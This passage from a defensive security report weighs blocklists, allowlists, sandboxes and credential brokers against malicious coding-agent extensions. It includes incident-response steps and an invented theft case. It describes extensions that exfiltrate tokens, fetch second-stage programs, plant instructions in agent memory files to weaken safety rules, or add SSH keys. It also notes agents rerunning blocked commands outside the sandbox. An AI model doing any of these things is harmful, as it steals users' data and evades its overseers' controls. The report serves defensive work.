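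These percentages come from measurements of machines connecting from outside. An extension that steals data makes an outgoing connection, so the percentages may not apply. A reviewer can also look more closely at any extension that contains a hardcoded public IP address, even if the address isn't on a blocklist.

### Honest sites that attackers control

Attackers also use legitimate sites they have broken into, and blocklisting such a site harms its owner. The 2026 study classes 10.7% of its 1.52 million domains as compromised, while Lim and colleagues class about 34% of their phishing domains that way.

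Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a compromised domain. The 2026 study counts a domain as compromised if it is popular or at least three years old. Lim and colleagues look for signs that an attacker registered the domain, such as a brand name in it, and count everything else as compromised. Half of their "compromised" domains with a known registration date were on APWG's list within 86 days of registration. That is very soon for a legitimate site to be set up and then broken into, so attackers probably registered some of these domains themselves without leaving the usual signs.

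Blocklists may be slow to include hijacked sites. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied domains that attackers took over because the owners had left them pointing at abandoned cloud resources. Security companies on VirusTotal had flagged only 135 of the hijacked domains, and two or more companies had flagged only 18. The study suggests that widespread listing takes at least two years. But few of the sites served malware, so list maintainers may have had little reason to add them.

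A narrow blocklist entry that expires early limits the harm to the site's owner. Registration age doesn't help identify such a site, because its old domain and good reputation are what make it useful to an attacker.

### Traffic that the list never sees

A DNS blocklist works only if the program uses the resolver that applies it. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) found malicious packages on npm and PyPI that sent DNS requests through Google's public resolver, which a firewall is less likely to block. In the six civil society organisations, people occasionally bypassed the blocklist by accident when they connected through USB internet dongles that used a different DNS service.

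A network administrator can block outgoing connections to other DNS services and apply the same blocklist at a web proxy. These measures protect only traffic that passes through the administrator's network, so a laptop on a home connection needs the filter installed on it.

Some malicious extensions contain no endpoint that a blocklist could use. The postmark-mcp package sent copies of emails through Postmark's own servers, and some extensions get the destination from a server while they run. Others only deliver a second program. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages in open-source registries, found that 34% of the packages downloaded another program.

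A scanner can sometimes find that program's address by following the download. ESET says its AI Skills Checker extracts every external URL in a skill, checks each against its own data, and traces downloads to the final program. To catch a hidden email recipient, the blocklist must include email addresses, and the check must read the extension's files rather than its traffic.

### A rough estimate for agent extensions

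A registry can estimate what fraction of malicious extensions it could stop by checking their files against a domain blocklist. The estimate is the product of three shares: the share of malicious extensions with an endpoint that a scanner can recover, the share of those endpoints that are on the attacker's own domain, and the share of those domains that are on the list before the extension first contacts them from the user's machine.

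All the values below are assumptions. Each result changes one input and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable endpoint | 60% | 80% | 95% | 4.8% to 7.6% |
| Attacker's own domain | 20% | 40% | 70% | 3.2% to 11.2% |
| Listed before first use | 5% | 20% | 60% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

With all three inputs in the middle, the list would stop 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6%, of malicious extensions.

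The 80% figure for recoverable endpoints is consistent with two findings. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 132 (84%) either contained a pattern for sending data out or ran injected commands or downloaded scripts. In the 2023 study of packages, 48 of the 58 malicious ones (83%) did not disguise their code.

The 40% estimate for attacker-owned domains comes from Unit 42's list of ten addresses, four of which were host names that a domain blocklist could cover. The range is wide because ten addresses from one company's investigation are little evidence.

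The 20% estimate for domains listed in time is the weakest of the three. The public lists of 2014 eventually covered about 25% of malware domains, and fewer before the domains were first used. The estimate is therefore generous for someone who installs an extension on the day it appears, and probably too low for someone who installs it months later. The high value of 60% is close to what the specialised malware lists achieved.

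Because the estimate is a product, doubling any input doubles the result, but timely listing matters most because its value is the least certain and has the most room to improve. Even if the list contained every attacker-owned domain in time, it would stop only 32% of malicious extensions because the other two inputs still apply. Adding IP addresses and full URLs could remove the restriction to attacker-owned domains and raise the middle estimate from 6% to 16%, if those entries were as timely as the domain entries. If 60% of the domains, IP addresses and URLs were listed in time, the estimate would rise to 48%.

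A filter that checks traffic at runtime doesn't need to recover the endpoint from the extension's files. If the hidden endpoints resemble the visible ones, the middle estimate for such a filter is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

A blocklist with a 6% catch rate would still produce useful alerts. Among the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, it would produce about ten correct matches and, at the false-match rate assumed earlier, one false match.

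The catch rate also depends heavily on a few large campaigns, which the average does not show. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they reflect a few large campaigns rather than the full range of possible attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills and attributed more than 40 similar skills to one party. Suppose one campaign with a single address accounts for half of all malicious extensions, and a blocklist catches about 6% of the rest. The list stops about 53% of all malicious extensions if it includes that address and about 3% if it doesn't.

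### Measuring a list against real extensions

A registry can replace these assumptions with measurements from its own records:

1. Collect the extensions that reviewers have confirmed as malicious, with the date each appeared.
2. Extract their endpoints and separate attacker-owned domains from IP addresses, shared services and hacked sites.
3. Check each endpoint against a saved copy of the list from the day the extension appeared, and again against copies from 7, 30 and 90 days later.
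4. Report coverage twice, once per extension and once per distinct endpoint, so that one large campaign can't dominate both figures.
5. Run the list against the endpoints of benign extensions and review every match by hand.

To measure how much a blocklist catches, a registry needs a set of extensions that it has confirmed as malicious without using that blocklist. *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) counts contact with a VirusTotal-flagged domain as one reason to label a package malicious. If a registry labelled extensions that way and then tested VirusTotal's flags on them, the flags would appear to catch more than they really do.

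Small samples also limit what can be concluded from the registry. If the list contains 10 of 50 distinct attacker-owned domains, the measured coverage is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Comparing two lists on the same 50 domains is more informative than comparing results from separate studies, because both lists are tested against the same attacks over the same period.

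## Choosing between blocklists, allowlists and other limits, and responding to a match

If a domain blocklist stops only about 6% of malicious extensions, as the rough estimate suggests, users need another control for the rest. An allowlist specifies the destinations that a program may contact, and the software blocks all others. Nobody has to know the attacker's address in advance, so the software blocks newly registered domains as well as those used in old campaigns.

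### What an allowlist stops

The invoice-totals skill needs only one outside service, the exchange rates at `xn--bcher-kva.example`. If the user allows only that host, the skill can't upload invoices to `files.example.com`, send `INVOICE_TOKEN` to `stats.example.net` or download a program from 192.0.2.10. The allowlist also blocks line 25 of `report.py`, whose destination no static technique could find.

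From the first day, an allowlist of package registries and code-hosting sites would have blocked seven of the ten ClawHub addresses that Unit 42 published. It might have allowed the other three, which are pages on shared sites such as GitHub.

An allowlist alert usually means that somebody forgot to list a host the task needs, whereas a blocklist alert points to a known attack and deserves an investigation. It makes sense to use both lists, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all let a deny rule override an allow rule. For example, a company could allow `*.hosting.example` because its own site is there, and still block `drop1.hosting.example`.

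### What an allowlist costs

The first drawback of allowlists is that they can break legitimate tasks. In *Network team allowlist*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who wanted to stop cloud agents from leaking data complained that the default list was too strict and blocked an MCP server. Connections can fail even when the host is permitted. Claude Code sends sandboxed traffic through a proxy, and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore proxy settings. Anthropic lets users exempt commands that use these drivers from the sandbox, but the commands then run with the user's full access and no network filter.

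Lists also need upkeep. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, an administrator's allowlist replaces user and project allowlists, so the administrator has to find out what everyone needs.

Asking the user about each new host avoids some of this work but causes approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people paying less attention the more often they click "approve". If a Claude Code user carelessly approves a host and chooses not to be asked again, the host stays open in later sessions. The list applies to the whole agent, so a host that the user approved for one skill is open to every other skill.

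Some products pass the decision to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the extra hosts a command needs, a second model reviews them, and an approval lasts only for that command. This saves the user clicks, but a model may be fooled as easily as a person by a host name that looks right, like the documentation domain in AIR's test.

The most serious weakness of allowlists is that a permitted service can still receive stolen data. OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its guide to internet access for cloud agents, lists the 71 domains in the preset for common dependencies, including github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anyone can open an account. Docker's *Local policy* describes a preset that permits `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the addresses of Microsoft's rented file storage, where an attacker can also rent space.

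Narrow allowlist entries limit where an extension can send data. Cursor's cloud agents upload screenshots to Amazon's storage service, and Cursor's *Security & Network* tells administrators to allow that exact host. A wildcard for the region would allow traffic to every customer's storage there. Scanning an extension's files for access tokens, like those in the Lark skill, catches some of the exfiltration that narrow entries miss.

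Proxies that don't decrypt traffic decide whether to allow a connection based on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to supply a permitted name and reach a different host.

### Network restrictions in current coding agents

By late 2026, most large coding agents limited network access in some way, but their defaults ranged from no access to no limit. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex, and GitHub documents the firewall for its Copilot agent. PromptArmor, a security company, keeps a guide to where each product stores these settings.

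| Agent | Default | What the user or administrator can choose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox off; once on, it asks about each new host | Hosts, wildcards and ports; refusal without asking | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries and other listed domains | Other access levels | Anthropic |
| Codex, local | No network for commands | Hosts and wildcards, through a separate proxy feature | OpenAI |
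| Codex, cloud | No internet while the agent works | An empty list, the 71 common domains, or everything; optional limit on request methods | OpenAI |
| Cursor, local | Refuses hosts that no rule allows | Hosts, wildcards and IP ranges, but not URL paths | Cursor |
| Cursor, cloud | Open internet | Default domains plus the user's own, or only the user's own | Cursor |
| GitHub Copilot, cloud | Firewall on, with a recommended list | Domains with their subdomains, or URLs down to a path | GitHub |

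Similar settings can behave differently. In Cursor, `*.example.com` includes `example.com` itself, but in Codex it doesn't, so a list copied from one to the other may permit more or less than its author intended. In local Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the `network_proxy` feature, which enforces the domain rules.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, so the domain list applies to a skill's script but not to hooks, local MCP servers or the agent's own web tool. The Hooks Automation skill, which copied out each tool result, could have bypassed this filter. To close the gap, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code program inside a container or virtual machine. Copilot's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps.

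Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox on native Windows, or if a required component is missing. If a sandboxed command fails, the agent may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting stops Claude Code from starting without a sandbox, setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the rerun, and `strictAllowlist` blocks unlisted hosts without asking the user.

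Some agents can limit request methods as well as hosts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how users of Codex in the cloud can permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally fetch information. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a similar "limited" mode for local Codex. This limit would have stopped the weather skill that posted the `.env` file to a request-capture site. It is much weaker against an attacker who plans for it, because a GET request can carry a key in its URL.

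### Reducing what an extension can steal

If data does get out, the damage depends on what the extension could read. VirusTotal recommends short-lived tokens that a separate program (a broker) issues for one task. If `INVOICE_TOKEN` could only read invoices and expired after an hour, an attacker who collected it that evening could not use it. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* suggests a separate GitHub account for each project, with access only to the repositories that project needs, but calls this cumbersome.

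Keeping the real secret away from the agent is safer still. InfoQ (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web does this for git. The sandbox holds a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the request, including whether it pushes to the permitted branch, and only then adds the real GitHub token.

Claude Code's local sandbox can do something similar, which Anthropic calls masking:

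1. The user lists an environment variable, such as `INVOICE_TOKEN`, and the hosts that may receive its real value.
2. Sandboxed commands see a placeholder instead of the token.
3. When a command sends the placeholder to a listed host, the proxy decrypts the request and substitutes the real token.
4. If the command sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets only the placeholder.

The second half of the first step is optional, but without it the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to every host on the allowlist. If that list includes a file-sharing site, a malicious script could upload the placeholder there and the proxy would replace it with the real token. Masking also can't stop a running script from using the token at the permitted host.

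Codex in the cloud provides secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Setup scripts have internet access, however, so a malicious package that runs code during installation could read the secrets and send them out. For local Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a rule that stops commands from reading any `.env` file in the project. Cursor's cloud agents can hide secrets from the model and reject commits that contain them. These measures prevent accidental leaks, but a script can read a secret directly without the model seeing it.

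A separate container for each extension limits both files and network access. The container for invoice-totals would hold the invoices folder and no SSH keys, and its allowlist would contain one host. Docker's *Default security posture* describes agent sandboxes that refuse all outgoing TCP connections unless a rule permits the destination. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* puts the agent in one container and a proxy in another. The proxy filters traffic and keeps a log. Separate containers suit MCP servers and scripts, but the instructions of skills active in the same session share one context, so the user also has to run a separate session for each skill.

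Decoy credentials, often called canary tokens, look like working keys but open nothing, and they alert their owner when someone tries to use them. They can reveal a theft after it happens, even if the data left through a messaging bot or code-hosting site that the network filter allowed. Legitimate programs have no reason to use a decoy, so false alarms should be rare. If each container holds a different decoy, the alert also identifies the container that leaked. A decoy gives no warning if the attacker never tries it or takes only documents.

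### Recommended combinations

An allowlist should be the main barrier wherever someone controls the agent's network. A blocklist is easy to add, and that person can use its matches to decide which refused connections to investigate. A registry doesn't control its users' networks, so it has to rely on checking the plugin files.

| Who | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual developer | Sandbox on, with a short allowlist and no standing approvals | It needs no threat data, and one person can maintain a short list |
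| | Whole agent in a container if an extension has hooks or a local MCP server | The built-in sandbox may not cover them |
| | Blocklist at the DNS resolver | Others maintain it, and it also covers programs outside the agent |
| | Short-lived tokens and a decoy key | Few individuals read network logs |
| Company | Central allowlist that employees can't widen | One team can do the upkeep for everyone |
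| | Text-sharing and request-capture sites on the agents' denylist | Few coding tasks need them, while a public blocklist can't list them without harming other users |
| | A broker or proxy that holds the credentials | A thief gets little from any one laptop |
| | Central logs, and approved extensions at pinned versions | The company can search for past connections and know who installed what |
| Registry | Blocklist of domains, IP addresses and URLs, checked on submission and daily | One check protects every user |
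| | Authors declare their destinations; a reviewer examines any others | Users get a ready-made allowlist for each extension |
| | Sandbox runs for new versions with alerts or unresolved addresses | Running everything would take too long |
| | A record of who installed each version | The registry can warn them later |

For a registry, having skills declare the domains they contact is more practical than refusing every unfamiliar domain. These declarations would restore a feature of ChatGPT Plugins and help users judge whether a skill's sandbox is strict enough, a problem that Li and colleagues raise.

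*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines several of these controls for its own staff. Its network policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample settings block pastebin.com and limit web search to cached results. Login credentials stay in the operating system's protected store. When security software reports unusual behaviour, a triage agent reads the Codex logs to see what the user asked for and which connections the proxy refused, and people review its analysis. OpenAI doesn't publish counts of attacks or false alarms, so this is an example of a workable design without measured results.

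### Responding to a match

If a scan finds a listed address in an extension that nobody has installed, the reviewer can reject the extension and report it. A match in network traffic, or in an extension already in use, needs a fuller response. Deleting the extension first would destroy evidence that the later steps need.

1. **Cut network access.** Isolate the machine but leave it on, so that its running programs remain available for inspection. Closing the agent isn't enough. The Polymarket skill that VirusTotal examined kept the attacker's terminal connection in a background process that could outlive the agent's task. For a remote MCP server, also withdraw its access to online accounts, since the operator can keep using that access from elsewhere.
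2. **Preserve the extension and logs.** Copy the whole folder and record its hash. Save the conversation files, agent settings, list of running programs, and DNS and proxy logs. Codex can export records of tool calls and approvals, but the export is off by default, so a company has to turn it on beforehand.
3. **Establish what the extension could read.** Start with every file the user's account could open and every environment variable the agent inherited. Remove from this list only what a container or a deny rule kept out of reach. A blocked request doesn't prove that nothing left, because an earlier request may have gone to another address.
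4. **Revoke and replace credentials.** Do this from a clean machine, since malware on the affected one could steal the replacements. Then check each service's own logs for use of the old credentials since the extension arrived.
5. **Look for changes that outlast removal.** Check the agent's memory and instruction files, scheduled jobs, hooks, MCP settings, shell startup files and the list of SSH keys that may log in.
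6. **Search other machines.** Look for every address in the extension, not just the one that matched, in logs and in installed files.
7. **Report it.** Send the registry and the blocklist maintainers the addresses, file hash, version, dates and evidence. If the data went to a shared service, report the account there too.

In the fifth step, responders used to ordinary malware may overlook the agent's own files. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted in a memory file, `MEMORY.md`, can survive after someone removes the skill that wrote them. VirusTotal found a skill called devinism whose installer adds text to `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which OpenClaw loads in every session. Devinism is presented as a harmless demonstration, but the same method could permanently weaken an agent's safety rules. Another skill, evilweather, shows the weather and then tries to add its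 author's SSH key to the machine, which could let the author log in even after the skill is removed.

Anthropic's list of files that sandboxed commands can't change is a useful checklist, because it covers settings, skills, hooks and startup files that could give an attacker lasting access. Cursor protects many similar files but leaves its folders for rules, skills and agents writable, so those need to be checked separately. If the extension installed a second program, it is safer to erase the machine and reinstall the operating system, because that program may have changed things that no checklist includes.

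### A made-up case

A company uses a DNS blocklist but no allowlist. One of its developers installs invoice-totals on 2 October, and the blocklist's maintainers add `stats.example.net` four days later.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 10:15 | The developer runs the skill. It sends `INVOICE_TOKEN` to `stats.example.net`, and `setup.sh` downloads and starts a program from 192.0.2.10 |
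| 3 October, 02:40 | Someone uses the token to download invoices; nobody notices |
| 6 October, 17:30 | The blocklist adds `stats.example.net` |
| 7 October, 09:05 | The developer runs the skill again. The resolver blocks the lookup and alerts the security team |
| 09:12 | The team isolates the laptop and leaves it on |
| 09:30 | The team copies the skill, conversation files and list of running programs |
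| 10:00 | Old logs show the connection to 192.0.2.10. The team now assumes that the attacker has every credential on the laptop |
| 10:20 | From another computer, the team revokes the invoice token, SSH keys and cloud keys. The invoice provider's logs reveal the download on 3 October |
| 11:45 | The team finds a new scheduled job and an added line in the agent's memory file, and decides to reinstall the laptop |
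| 13:30 | A search of the company's logs finds a second laptop that contacted 192.0.2.10 but never looked up `stats.example.net` |
| 15:00 | The team reports both addresses, the skill's hash and the dates to the registry and the list's maintainers |

The blocklist raised the alarm five days after the theft. An allowlist would have refused both connections on 2 October. A decoy cloud key on the laptop could have raised an alarm as soon as the attacker tried to use it. The second laptop had run only `setup.sh`, so a search for only the listed domain would have missed it.
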